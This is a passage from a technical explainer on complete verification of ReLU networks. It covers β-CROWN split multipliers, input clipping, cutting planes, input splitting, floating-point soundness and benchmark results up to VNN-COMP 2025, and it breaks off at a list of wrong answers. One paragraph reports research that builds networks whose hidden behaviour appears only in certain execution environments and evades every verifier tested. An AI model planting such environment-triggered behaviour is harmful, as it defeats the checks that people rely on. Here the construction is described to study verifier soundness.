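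Certificates reduce this risk, even if the solver's multipliers are slightly wrong. Suppose the solver returns 0.9999999 and 1 for Example B's infeasible leaf. The combination is then

−0.0000001·x ≤ −0.5.

The x terms no longer cancel, but x lies between −1 and 1, so the left-hand side is at least −0.0000001 and the contradiction remains. A checker that uses exact fractions can confirm this without relying on the solver. The check fails only if the errors are as large as the contradiction. Isac and colleagues found many failed certificates for just one of their 113 properties, and suspect that its equations contain very small coefficients.

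Example A is harder because its true minimum is exactly 0, so a rounding error that produces −0.000000001 leaves the property unproved. If the verifier treats such values as 0, it will also certify a false property whose true minimum is −0.000000001. A verifier with a floating-point solver can therefore be complete only for properties that hold or fail by more than its numerical error. The remaining cases require exact arithmetic, for example from an SMT solver, so Isac and colleagues pass rejected leaves to cvc5. They do not use it for whole networks because earlier work had found SMT solvers highly ineffective for that.

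A verifier that uses exact arithmetic still does not account for rounding in the deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* illustrates this with the sum 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. In double precision with downward rounding, evaluating it from left to right gives 0, because 2^53 + 1 has no exact representation. Subtracting 2^53 before adding 1 gives 1. Different hardware and software may add numbers in different orders, and *TAO* (2025) names the scheduling of operations on the hardware as one source of such variation. *No Soundness in the Real World* uses these differences to construct networks with hidden behaviour that appears only in certain environments, and every verifier it tested failed to bound their outputs correctly.

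Some researchers verify the floating-point calculation directly. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) does this for robustness, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) applies general-purpose program verifiers to neural-network code. On 912 tasks, without added models of the mathematical library functions, the program verifier ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. Another tool, CBMC, gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones, and reached no verdict on the other 420.

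## Respecting the splits without an LP solver

Bound propagation can account for the split constraints without calling an LP solver. β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds one adjustable number per split to CROWN's backward pass. When these numbers are optimal, its bound in a leaf is exact. Other methods use the splits to shrink the input box or turn proved subproblems into new constraints. Still others divide the input region instead, so conflicting splits never arise.

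### A multiplier for each split

At each hidden layer, CROWN's backward pass has a lower bound on f in the form of a weighted sum of pre-activations plus a constant. β-CROWN changes this sum before substituting the layer below. For each split neuron it takes a number β ≥ 0, a Lagrange multiplier, and

- subtracts βh if the split is h ≥ 0
- adds βh if the split is h ≤ 0.

For every input that satisfies the split, the extra term is zero or negative, so the sum stays at or below f throughout the subproblem, whatever the value of β. The extra term is positive for inputs that violate the split. It therefore raises the linear function in the part of the box outside the subproblem, where CROWN's minimum may be misleadingly low.

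The pass then continues as usual. β-CROWN replaces h in the new terms with the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs that defines it. This changes the coefficients of those outputs and can change which of the two lines the method picks for an unstable neuron in an earlier layer. At the input, the result is a linear function of x whose coefficients depend on the multipliers, and the closed formula gives its minimum over the box. If every β is 0, the bound equals CROWN's. Wang and colleagues point out that the only change to an existing CROWN program is this one extra term per ReLU layer.

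The same method follows from a general technique for constrained minimisation. For a network with one hidden layer, write L(x) for CROWN's linear bound and E(x, β) for the sum of the extra terms. Consider

min over x in the box of [max over β ≥ 0 of (L(x) + E(x, β))].

If x satisfies all the splits, the best choice is β = 0 and the inner maximum is L(x). If x violates a split, the inner maximum is infinite, because that split's multiplier can grow without limit, so the outer minimum never selects such an x. This expression takes the splits fully into account, but it is no easier to compute than the original problem. β-CROWN swaps the two operations:

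max over β ≥ 0 of [min over x in the box of (L(x) + E(x, β))].

Swapping in this direction can only lower the value, so the bound remains sound. The inner minimum now has a closed-form solution. Gradient ascent can search for good multipliers β the same way it searches for good slopes α, resetting any negative β to 0. In deeper networks, β-CROWN repeats the swap at every layer.

### Example B with multipliers

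In the leaf of Example B where the first neuron is on and the second is off, CROWN minimises x + 0.1 over the whole interval and gets −0.9. The splits are x ≥ 0 and x − 0.5 ≤ 0, so β-CROWN minimises

x + 0.1 − β1·x + β2(x − 0.5) = (1 − β1 + β2)x + 0.1 − 0.5β2.

The minimum over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 is 0.1 − 0.5β2 − |1 − β1 + β2|. This expression is largest at β1 = 1 and β2 = 0, where it equals 0.1, the true minimum in this leaf.

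Gradient ascent finds these values easily. At β1 = β2 = 0, the linear function is smallest at x = −1, where each unit of β1 raises it by 1. Increasing β1 in steps of 0.25 improves the bound from −0.90 to −0.65, −0.40, −0.15 and then 0.10. Each unit of β2 would lower the function by 1.5 at x = −1, so β2 stays at 0.

The leaf with the first neuron off and the second on contains no inputs. Here β-CROWN minimises

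0.6 − x + β1·x − β2(x − 0.5) = (β1 − β2 − 1)x + 0.6 + 0.5β2.

If β1 = 1 + β2, x cancels and the bound is 0.6 + 0.5β2, which grows without limit as β2 increases. If the leaf contained an input, no sound lower bound could exceed the value of f at that input, so unlimited growth proves that the leaf is empty. The bound grows when both multipliers increase by equal amounts, and the Farkas certificate for this leaf also used equal multipliers for the two splits.

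A verifier can discard a subproblem once its bound reaches 0, so the bound does not need to keep growing. Here, β1 = 0.4 and β2 = 0 are enough. In Example A, the bounds in the two leaves with conflicting splits rise from −1 only to 0, because x = 0 satisfies both splits, but a bound of 0 is enough to prove the property.

To detect infeasible subproblems, Wang and colleagues check whether a subproblem's lower bound exceeds the current upper bound on the true minimum. This test also discards some subproblems that contain inputs. In Example B, f(0) = 0.1 gives an upper bound, and the leaf with both neurons on has a lower bound of 0.6, so the test discards it. This is still correct, because the minimum of f over the region cannot lie in that leaf.

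### Equivalence with the linear program

The multipliers β are the dual variables of the split constraints in the linear program from the previous section. If both methods use the same fixed intermediate bounds, the best α and β give exactly the optimum of this LP (Wang et al., Corollary 3.2.1). With β-CROWN, tuned bound propagation therefore gives the same bound as the LP again, as it did before the split constraints were added.

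Splitting only the first neuron of Example B illustrates this. CROWN's bounds are then −0.90 for h1 ≥ 0 and −0.40 for h1 ≤ 0. With multipliers, the functions to minimise are

- h1 ≥ 0: 0.75x − 0.15 − βx, which gives −0.15 with β = 0.75
- h1 ≤ 0: −0.25x − 0.15 + βx, which gives −0.15 with β = 0.25.

The linear programs also give −0.15 in both cases. Neither method proves the property yet, because the second neuron's upper line still uses the limits for the whole interval, −1.5 and 0.5.

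β-CROWN can tighten those limits as well, using separate multipliers for each intermediate bound. Given x ≥ 0, a lower bound on h2 = x − 0.5 is the minimum of x − 0.5 − β'x, which equals −0.5 when β' = 1. The second neuron's upper line then becomes 0.5(h2 + 0.5) = 0.5x, so the margin is at least x − 0.5x + 0.1 = 0.5x + 0.1. A multiplier of 0.5 for the split removes the x term and leaves 0.1. In the case x ≤ 0, the same technique shows that h2 is at most −0.5, so the second neuron is off and the bound is again 0.1. One split now proves the property, although an LP with the original intermediate bounds needs a second split.

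This extra tuning is slow because, in a network with m layers of n neurons, the bounds for all the neurons can involve on the order of m²n² variables. Sharing variables among the neurons of a layer reduces this to m²n, but Wang and colleagues still found the tuning too slow to repeat in every subproblem, so after the first split their verifier updates only the bounds of the neurons it splits. This makes the bounds looser but lets the verifier examine many more subproblems in the same time.

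### Completeness and the search for multipliers

Wang and colleagues state in Theorem 3.3 that branch and bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete. In a leaf, only the multipliers remain to be tuned. The bound is concave in them, so every local maximum is global, and the maximum equals the exact minimum of the margin in the leaf. MathWorks, whose MATLAB software provides an interface to α,β-CROWN, also describes β-CROWN as complete for networks whose only nonlinearities are piecewise linear, but warns of significant memory use and runtime.

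The theorem requires the verifier to find the best multipliers, and a short search may not reach them. Wang and colleagues used 20 steps of Adam, a gradient method that adapts the size of each step, in their experiments. The step size for β started at 0.05 and shrank by 2% per step. If all 20 steps go in the same direction, a multiplier moves from 0 to about 0.83. In the feasible leaf of Example B, which needs β1 = 1, the bound would stop at about −0.07, slightly too low for a proof. If all the output weights were 100 times larger, β1 would have to reach 100.

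A short search can miss an infeasible subproblem for the same reason. The verifier remains sound, because it keeps a subproblem it could have discarded and splits it further, but this takes time. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that because search trees become so large, verifiers rely heavily on heuristics and other techniques to prune infeasible subproblems.

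At a leaf there is nothing left to split, so the search for multipliers has to converge. For this case, Wang and colleagues propose a line search, which chooses the length of each step by checking how far the bound keeps improving. The direction of the step matters too, because the bound contains absolute values and therefore has kinks. In Example B's infeasible leaf, the bound is

0.6 + 0.5β2 − |β1 − β2 − 1|.

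A line search from zero raises β1 to 1 and reaches a bound of 0.6. From there, increasing either multiplier alone lowers the bound, but increasing both together raises it. Automatic differentiation programs usually set the derivative of |t| at t = 0 to 0. The gradient they compute at this kink then points towards increasing β2 alone, so a line search along it makes no progress. A bound of 0.6 is enough to discard this leaf, but a search that stalls at a negative bound would leave a leaf undecided. Gradient steps of slowly decreasing length avoid this problem because they cross the kink back and forth while both multipliers grow.

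Even a search that converges may not reach its limit in finitely many steps. If the true minimum in a leaf is exactly 0, the bound may approach 0 from below without reaching it. A verifier can pass such a leaf to an LP solver that uses exact arithmetic.

When a property is false, an LP solver returns the minimising input directly, whereas the multiplier calculation may give only the minimum value. In the earlier example with a counterexample at x = 0.3, both splits in the leaf with the first neuron on and the second off amount to x ≥ 0.3, and the linear function is 1.5x − 0.5. Multipliers that add up to 1.5 turn this function into the constant −0.05, which is the exact minimum. Every x in the interval minimises a constant, so the calculation does not identify the counterexample. At the centre of the interval, for example, the network outputs 0.4, not −0.05. The verifier can recover x = 0.3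 from a rule of linear programming: at the optimum, any constraint with a positive multiplier holds with equality, which here gives x − 0.3 = 0.

Most runs end before the search reaches a leaf. Wang and colleagues' algorithm also stops when the list of unproved subproblems reaches a memory limit, or when the lower and upper bounds on the minimum differ by less than a chosen tolerance. In either case, the property may still be undecided.

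### Clipping the input box

A split can also rule out part of the input box. In Example B, the split x ≥ 0 shortens the interval from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. The clipping methods of Zhou and colleagues extend this to networks with many inputs.

*Relaxed clipping* takes one linear constraint at a time and computes how far each input can range while the others vary freely within the box. Suppose x and y lie between −1 and 1 and a split requires 2x + y + 2 ≤ 0. Since y is at least −1, x can be at most −0.5. Since x is at least −1, y can be at most 0. The new box is the smallest one that contains every point of the original box satisfying the constraint, and a simple formula gives its sides.

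In deeper layers, a pre-activation h is not a linear function of the input, but CROWN has already computed linear upper and lower bounds on it. For a split h ≥ 0, the verifier uses the weaker, linear condition that the upper bound is at least 0, which is true wherever h ≥ 0. For a split h ≤ 0, it uses the condition that the lower bound is at most 0.

The verifier then recomputes the intermediate bounds by evaluating each neuron's stored linear bounds over the smaller box, without a new backward pass. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that this can take 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full recomputation.

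The table shows the effect in Example B after splitting only the first neuron.

| Method | Bound for h1 ≥ 0 | Bound for h1 ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | −0.90 | −0.40 |
| β-CROWN or LP, original intermediate bounds | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Clipped box, original intermediate bounds | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Clipped box, recomputed intermediate bounds | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the last row, when x is between 0 and 1, h2 is between −0.5 and 0.5, so CROWN's bound on the margin is 0.5x + 0.1. When x is between −1 and 0, h2 is at most −0.5, so both neurons are off and the margin is 0.1. The margin is positive in both cases, so one split proves the property.

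A box cannot represent a diagonal cut. If a split requires x − y ≥ 0, both x and y can still take any value from −1 to 1, so relaxed clipping removes nothing. *Complete clipping* instead applies the constraint directly to each neuron's bounds, using a multiplier as β-CROWN does. For the earlier pre-activation y − 0.5x − 1, it adds β(x − y), which is never negative in the subproblem. The maximum over the square is then

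|1 − β| + |β − 0.5| − 1.

This function bends only at β = 0.5 and β = 1, so the method can find its minimum by checking these two values. Both give −0.5, which proves that the neuron is always off.

With n inputs there are at most n bends, and sorting them takes on the order of n log n operations. With several constraints, complete clipping adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi, an LP solver, when it was stopped after ten iterations. The two had similar accuracy.

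Clipping detects some inconsistent splits, for example when a single constraint excludes the whole box, but it misses others. Suppose two splits require

x ≥ y + 0.1  and  y ≥ x + 0.1.

Adding the two constraints gives 0 ≥ 0.2, so no input satisfies both. But one pass of relaxed clipping only shrinks each input's range from [−1, 1] to [−0.9, 0.9], and the box doesn't become empty until the eleventh pass. If the gap were 0.001 instead of 0.1, it would take about a thousand passes. With three inputs, relaxed clipping may make no progress. The constraints x + y + z ≥ 0.5 and x + y + z ≤ −0.5 contradict each other, but each alone allows every input its full range from −1 to 1.

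Adjusting one multiplier at a time can fail as well. In the network

f(x, y) = ReLU(x − y − 0.1) + ReLU(y − x − 0.1) + 0.1,

the leaf with both neurons on has the two contradictory constraints above, and its linear function is the constant −0.1. With multipliers, the bound is

−0.1 + 0.1(β1 + β2) − 2|β1 − β2|.

From β1 = β2 = 0, raising either multiplier alone lowers the bound, so a search that changes one multiplier at a time never leaves its starting point. Raising both to 0.5 gives a bound of 0 and settles the leaf. β-CROWN can raise both because its gradient steps change all the multipliers at once. Clipping therefore complements the multipliers, and Zhou and colleagues run it together with β-CROWN.

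### Cutting planes and multi-neuron constraints

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) presents GCP-CROWN, which extends bound propagation from split constraints to arbitrary cutting planes. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that the real network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate.

A cutting plane can settle both running examples without any split. In Example B, the second neuron's output g2 = ReLU(x − 0.5) is never larger than the first neuron's output g1 = ReLU(x). The triangle relaxation allows g1 = 0 and g2 = 0.25 at x = 0, and the cut g2 ≤ g1 excludes this point. Adding the cut to the margin with a multiplier gives

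g1 − g2 + 0.1 + β(g2 − g1),

which is 0.1 when β = 1. In Example A, the same cut and multiplier give 0.

Finding useful cuts is harder than using them. GCP-CROWN takes its cuts from a general-purpose MILP solver, although according to its paper, methods designed for neural networks might produce stronger cuts faster. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduces BICCOS, which instead derives cuts from subproblems that branch and bound has already proved.

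Suppose the verifier has proved the subproblem in which two neurons are both on. That subproblem contains no counterexample, so any remaining counterexample must have at least one of these neurons off. In terms of the 0/1 variables of the mixed-integer encoding, this means

a1 + a2 ≤ 1.

The inequality may exclude real inputs, but only those where the verifier has already proved that the margin is nonnegative. For a general subproblem, the verifier sums *a* over the neurons that are on and 1 − *a* over the neurons that are off, and requires the total to be at most the number of splits minus one.

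The cut also helps in other branches of the search tree, where the verifier may not have split these neurons, leaving a1 and a2 free to take any value between 0 and 1. If both neurons have the upper limit u = 1, the encoding requires g1 ≤ a1 and g2 ≤ a2, so the cut implies g1 + g2 ≤ 1. Separate triangles may allow this sum to reach 2. Cuts with fewer terms exclude more, since a cut from k splits rules out one in 2^k activation patterns.

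*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* presents MN-BaB, a verifier that combines branch and bound with joint constraints on groups of neurons. These constraints help it prove subproblems after splitting fewer neurons. The completeness proof doesn't use them and relies instead on the optimal β in each leaf. Each bound takes longer to compute with the constraints, so they save time only if they shrink the search tree enough to compensate.

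### Splitting the input region

A verifier can also divide the input box, usually by cutting it in half along one input. Both halves are boxes, so CROWN's closed formula gives the exact minimum of its linear bound over each half without multipliers. Neither half is empty, so the verifier needs no feasibility check. Cutting at x = 0 proves both running examples. In Example A, each half fixes the state of both neurons and gives a bound of 0. In Example B, the halves are the same two clipped intervals as before, and each gives a bound of 0.1.

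Clipping can help here too. The verifier can remove any part of a box where CROWN's linear lower bound on the margin is at least 0, because the property is already proved there. In Example B, CROWN's usual rule sets α = 1 and gives f(x) ≥ 0.75x − 0.15. This bound falls to −0.90 at x = −1, but it proves the property for every x ≥ 0.2. On the remaining interval, from −1 to 0.2, the second neuron is always off and the same rule sets α = 0 for the first neuron, which gives a lower bound of 0.1. Two passes prove the property without any split. The slope α = 0.25 gives the best overall bound, −0.15, but its linear bound is negative everywhere, so clipping with it would have removed nothing. Zhou and colleagues clip after cutting a box in half, so that each half gets its own, tighter box.

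The main drawback is that the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every input's range once produces 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and a 925-digit number of boxes for a small colour photograph with 3,072 input values. A verifier can choose which inputs to cut, but Wang and colleagues describe the input dimension as the limit of this approach. For such photographs, verifiers usually split neurons instead.

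Input splitting is also guaranteed to finish under different conditions from neuron splitting. As a box shrinks, the intermediate bounds move closer together, and the gaps between each ReLU and its lines shrink in proportion. If the true minimum of f is positive, every small enough box has a positive bound, and the search ends with a proof. If the minimum is negative, f is also negative at inputs near the minimum, so evaluating the network at the centre of each box eventually finds a counterexample.

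If the minimum is exactly 0, the search may never end. Example A avoids this only because the first cut falls exactly on the bend at x = 0. Moving the bend gives

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 1/3),

which is still 0 everywhere. Repeatedly halving the interval from −1 to 1 produces cuts at 0, 1/2, 1/4 and other fractions whose denominators are powers of two, so no cut ever falls on 1/3. One interval always contains the bend in its interior, and there both neurons remain unstable. With the best α, its bound goes from −4/9 to −2/9, −1/9 and −1/18. It halves with every cut but never reaches 0. Splitting the two neurons instead creates only four leaves, and with the right multipliers β-CROWN gives a bound of 0 in each of them.

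## Speed and certification rate against exact methods

To certify a network, one can run CROWN once, run branch and bound with fast bounds, or use a solver for linear or mixed-integer programs. One pass of CROWN usually takes seconds but can leave many true properties unproved. The other two can decide every property in principle, so the practical measure is how many they decide before time runs out.

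### What the benchmarks measure

Verified accuracy can fall short of 100% because the network is wrong or open to attack on some images, or because the verifier fails on images where the network is robust. Researchers separate these causes by attacking the network. The share of images still classified correctly under attack is an upper limit on verified accuracy, and the true share of robust images lies between verified accuracy and this limit. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the input in small steps that lower the margin and returns it to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it.

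Papers on complete verifiers usually report the average time per property and the timeout rate, the share of properties still undecided at the time limit. A few timeouts can dominate the average. On one network, Wang and colleagues report an average of 118 seconds for β-CROWN over 100 properties, with three timeouts at a one-hour limit. If each timeout counts as a full hour, the three account for 10,800 of the 11,823 total seconds, and the other 97 properties averaged about 10.5 seconds.

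### Fast bounds against linear programs

The comparisons that established branch and bound with fast bounds date from 2020 and 2021. They used three robustly trained classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks, called Base, Wide and Deep, have 3,172, 6,244 and 3,756 ReLUs. Each property specifies an image, a radius ε and one wrong class that the network must not predict.

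Xu and colleagues gave every verifier one processor core and one hour per property, plus a GPU if the method could use one. In the table, BaBSR refers to the BaBSR branching rule combined with linear programs. MIPplanet is a mixed-integer solver adapted to neural networks, and Fast-and-Complete is the verifier of Xu and colleagues.

| Verifier | Source of the bounds | Wide: average time, timeouts | Deep: average time, timeouts |
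|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet | Mixed-integer program | 3,088 s, 79.4% | 2,843 s, 73.6% |
| BaBSR | Linear programs | 3,326 s, 50.3% | 2,855 s, 54.0% |
| GNN-online | Linear programs, learned choice of splits | 1,642 s, 19.0% | 1,846 s, 18.4% |
| BDD+ BaBSR | Layer-by-layer optimisation on a GPU | 511 s, 11.4% | 230 s, 4.4% |
| Fast-and-Complete | Tuned CROWN on a GPU | 375 s, 8.5% | 81.6 s, 1.6% |

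On the Deep model, Fast-and-Complete was 35 times faster than BaBSR on average. The true speedup is probably larger, because more than half of BaBSR's runs hit the time limit.

Fast-and-Complete is faster than BaBSR because it processes each subproblem much more quickly. On the easiest properties of the Base network, where neither verifier timed out, it examined an average of 2,589 subproblems per property, compared with 585 for BaBSR, because its bounds were looser. But each subproblem took about 5 milliseconds, compared with 0.9 seconds for BaBSR, so the whole search was 44 times faster.

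That advantage depends on tuning the slopes α, both on Base and on the larger networks. Verification with untuned CROWN bounds in GPU batches was slightly slower than BaBSR on every set of properties, averaging 2,999 seconds on Deep. Tuning α without batches reduced the Deep average to 287 seconds, and tuning with batches reduced it to 81.6 seconds.

Fast-and-Complete's advantage over BaBSR was smaller on hard properties. Xu and colleagues classed a property as easy if BaBSR took less than 800 seconds on it and hard if it took more than 2,400. On the hard properties of Base, Fast-and-Complete averaged 634 seconds and timed out on 13.0%, while BaBSR averaged 2,875 seconds and timed out on 35.2%. This is a speedup of 4.5 instead of 44, although the one-hour limit again reduces the measured difference. BDD+ BaBSR, which also avoids linear programs, did about as well as Fast-and-Complete, averaging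 628 seconds and timing out on 13.4%.

Wang and colleagues then tested β-CROWN on 100 properties for each network, again with a limit of one hour. The results for Base were:

| Verifier | Average time | Timeouts | Average number of subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet | 2,850 s | 68% | not reported |
| BaBSR | 2,368 s | 36% | 1,021 |
| ERAN | 806 s | 5% | not reported |
| Fast-and-Complete | 695 s | 17% | 119,523 |
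| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 s | 3% | 208,018 |

ERAN, a verifier based on abstract interpretation, was slower on average than Fast-and-Complete but left far fewer properties undecided. A user who needs as many answers as possible within an hour would have preferred ERAN.

These figures come from different machines. Wang and colleagues took the ERAN results from the 2020 competition and most of the others from the papers on those methods. Their GPU, an RTX 3090, was newer than the GTX 1080 Ti that Xu and colleagues used. To check how much the hardware mattered, Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on a single processor core without a GPU. It averaged 249 seconds on Base and timed out on 4% of the properties, which was still far better than BaBSR. With the GPU, it examined 26 times as many subproblems on average but settled only one more property out of 100. On Deep, where every property was fairly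 easy, the GPU reduced the average time from 47 to 5.7 seconds.

MIPplanet is also a weak representative of mixed-integer programming because it chooses the neurons to split at random, and better choices could improve its results. Its rank also depends on the sample of properties. On Wide, it timed out more often than BaBSR in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, but slightly less often on the 100 properties that Wang and colleagues used, where MIPplanet timed out on 46% and BaBSR on 49%.

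### What a single pass loses

Wang and colleagues also measured verified accuracy on 1,000 images per network, which shows how many robust images one pass of CROWN misses. The table gives the average time per image in brackets. PRIMA is the verifier that relaxes groups of neurons jointly. CROWN ran on a CPU here, so its times would be shorter on a GPU.

| Network | CROWN | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Upper limit |
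|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected, 5 × 100 | 16.0% (0.7 s) | 51.0% (159 s) | 69.9% (102 s) | 84.2% |
| Digits, ConvSmall | 15.8% (3 s) | 59.8% (42 s) | 72.7% (7 s) | 73.2% |
| Digits, ConvBig | 71.1% (21 s) | 77.5% (11 s) | 79.3% (3.1 s) | 80.4% |
| Photographs, ConvBig | 42.1% (43 s) | 48.3% (176 s) | 51.6% (15.3 s) | 55.0% |
| Photographs, ResNet | 24.1% (1 s) | 24.8% (1.7 s) | 24.8% (1.6 s) | 24.8% |

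The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, and the photographs from CIFAR-10. Of the 1,000 images tested on ConvSmall, 268 are either misclassified or successfully attacked. CROWN, which makes a single pass, certifies 158 of the remaining 732 and leaves 574 undecided. β-CROWN takes a few more seconds per image and leaves only 5 undecided.

On the ResNet, only 248 images are both correctly classified and resistant to the attack. CROWN certifies 241 of them, and β-CROWN certifies the other 7. The low verified accuracy of 24.8% is therefore due to the network, and no verifier could improve it.

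Size does not explain the contrast between these networks. ConvBig for digits has four convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, but CROWN comes much closer to the upper limit on it than on the small fully connected network. β-CROWN is also faster on ConvBig than on the other two digit networks in the table.

### How training changes the loss

CROWN's bound is loose only at unstable neurons, and training influences how many neurons are unstable and how much they affect the margin. If an unstable neuron's pre-activation h is bounded between l and u over the input region, the upper line is farthest from the ReLU at h = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). For an interval of width 2, this gap is −ul/2.

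| Intermediate bounds | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| l = −1, u = 1 | 0.5 |
| l = −0.1, u = 1.9 | 0.095 |
| l = 0, u = 2 | 0 |

Changing its constant alone can move the neuron from the first row to the last. Training that rewards tight bounds can make such changes throughout the network. It can also reduce the output weights of neurons that remain unstable, since each weight multiplies that neuron's gap.

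Adversarial training searches for inputs that fool the network and trains the network to classify them correctly. It does not directly reward networks that are easy for CROWN to verify. The network may become robust but still have many unstable neurons whose pre-activations depend on each other in ways that CROWN ignores. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, CROWN certified only 1.0% of the test images for an adversarially trained digit classifier, while β-CROWN certified 70.5%, so most of the images were robust even though CROWN could not certify them. An adversarial attack showed that at most 76.5% could be certified by any method.

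Salman and colleagues' measurements agree with this explanation. The tightest single-neuron relaxation left far fewer robust images uncertified on a network trained with a relaxed bound than on an adversarially trained one. Training that favoured easy certification would explain the ResNet's tiny gap.

Wang and colleagues note that before 2021, verifiers usually reached reasonable verified accuracy only on networks trained for verification. Branch and bound with fast bounds extended this to larger networks that were not trained for verification. This matters to anyone who has to certify a network someone else trained.

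### Tighter relaxations without splitting

A verifier can also try to improve on CROWN with a better relaxation instead of branch and bound. Wang and colleagues compared both options on seven adversarially trained networks, using 200 images for each. Three of the networks appear below, with ε = 0.3 for digits and 2/255 for photographs. The results for the semidefinite method are the ones its developers published.

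| Method | Digits, CNN-A | Photographs, CNN-A | Photographs, CNN-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1.0% (0.1 s) | 35.5% (0.6 s) | 21.5% (0.5 s) |
| α-CROWN | 14.0% (2.7 s) | 36.0% (2.0 s) | 21.5% (5.5 s) |
| LP with α-CROWN's intermediate bounds | 14.0% (40 s) | 36.0% (122 s) | 21.5% (977 s) |
| Semidefinite | 43.4% (over 20 h) | 39.6% (over 25 h) | 32.8% (over 25 h) |
| PRIMA | 44.5% (136 s) | 41.5% (4.8 s) | 38.0% (344 s) |
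| β-CROWN | 70.5% (21 s) | 44.0% (5.8 s) | 46.5% (32 s) |
| Upper limit | 76.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% |

α-CROWN and the linear program had the same verified accuracy on all seven networks, as theory predicts for equal intermediate bounds. But the linear program took between 15 and 363 times as long. For a region that the verifier has not yet split, an LP solver therefore gained nothing over tuned bound propagation in these tests.

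The semidefinite method certified many more digits than the linear program, but it took two to three GPU hours for each property. Wang and colleagues estimate that checking 200 images against all the classes of one network would take 5,400 GPU hours, so they quoted the published figures. They also compared the semidefinite method's bounds with β-CROWN's on 100 images for each of two networks. β-CROWN's bound after 3 minutes was tighter in every case than the semidefinite bound, which took 178 minutes on average.

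PRIMA was the strongest method that does not split. On the photographs with CNN-A, it was slightly faster than β-CROWN but certified 2.5 percentage points fewer images. Unlike a tighter relaxation, which improves one bound, branch and bound can keep improving its result for as long as it runs.

### What the split constraints are worth

Fast-and-Complete ignores the split constraints when it propagates bounds, while β-CROWN uses them, so comparing the two gives an estimate of how much the incompleteness of CROWN-style bounds matters in practice. The published times also reflect differences in hardware and code, but Wang and colleagues ran their own program with the multipliers β switched off as well, and report that this version performs better than the original Fast-and-Complete.

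Switching on the multipliers raised verified accuracy on the seven networks by 0 to 8.5 percentage points. For CNN-B on photographs, accuracy rose from 38.5% to 46.5%, and the average time fell from 64 to 32 seconds. For the digit classifier, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 70.5%. Even without the multipliers, branch and bound certified far more digits than one pass of CROWN or α-CROWN. Most of the gain on digits came from splitting itself, and using the multipliers to enforce the splits added a smaller but useful amount.

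Tuning the intermediate bounds together with the output bound also reduced the average time from 140 to 118 seconds on Base and from 91 to 78 on Wide. On Deep it increased the average from 5.2 to 5.7 seconds, because the properties there were easy enough to prove with looser bounds.

These experiments measure the effect over the whole search, not just in leaves. Most runs end before the search reaches a leaf. Wang and colleagues don't count leaves or infeasible subproblems, but the total number of subproblems gives some indication of depth. On Deep, β-CROWN examined an average of 41 subproblems per property, so a typical search could have split at most a few dozen of the network's 3,756 ReLUs on any path. On Base the average was about 208,000, but a balanced search tree of that size is only about 17 levels deep. Such searches reach leaves only if very few neurons are unstable or if some branches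 grow much deeper than others. In practice, ignoring the splits therefore mostly leads to extra subproblems and timeouts.

### The 2025 competition

VNN-COMP allows a fairer comparison than the 2021 papers because the organisers run every tool themselves, on equally priced cloud machines. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and an incorrect one loses 150. The organisers scale the scores so the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Time limits are much shorter than an hour, for example 116 seconds for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks and 20 seconds for a set of sentence classifiers.

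Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600 on the regular benchmarks in the 2025 round. NeuralSAT, which combines bound propagation with techniques from SAT solvers, came second with 1,430.2. PyRAT, which is based on abstract interpretation, came third with 1,228.4. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools seem to be converging on branch and bound with linear bound propagation on GPUs.

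α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 properties, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. It solved every instance on at least ten of the 16 regular benchmarks. One of these encodes random Boolean formulas as ReLU networks, much like the construction that proves verification NP-hard. The formulas have up to 100 variables, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a tool called CORA each solved all 100 instances. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and these instances were evidently not the worst.

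Two image benchmarks remained difficult for α,β-CROWN. One uses networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters that sort photographs into 100 classes. Its proposers trained the networks with CROWN's bounds, then removed every property that plain CROWN can prove in a single pass. Within 100 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN proved 100 of the 200 properties and refuted 29, leaving 71 undecided. The other benchmark uses networks with seven layers of 250 neurons and deliberately short time limits, and α,β-CROWN left 27 of its 180 properties undecided.

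The number of parameters alone does not predict how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark of image-generating networks includes some with 68 million parameters but only five inputs that can vary. Three tools solved all 21 instances in this benchmark. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input region instead of the neurons. The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, in the extended track. Some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change.

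The α,β-CROWN team credits part of its progress in 2025 to Clip-and-Verify. The team reports that clipping can more than halve both the problem size and the total running time in tests on Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controller keeps a system stable. The tool also included BICCOS cutting planes. The competition scores cover the whole tool, so they do not show how much either method contributed.

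### Wrong answers

The organisers of the competition scored the results twice, because some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. The stricter rule accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property on the organisers' machine. The second rule allows a tolerance of one millionth. Kaulen and colleagues list these incorrect results, including missing counterexamples:

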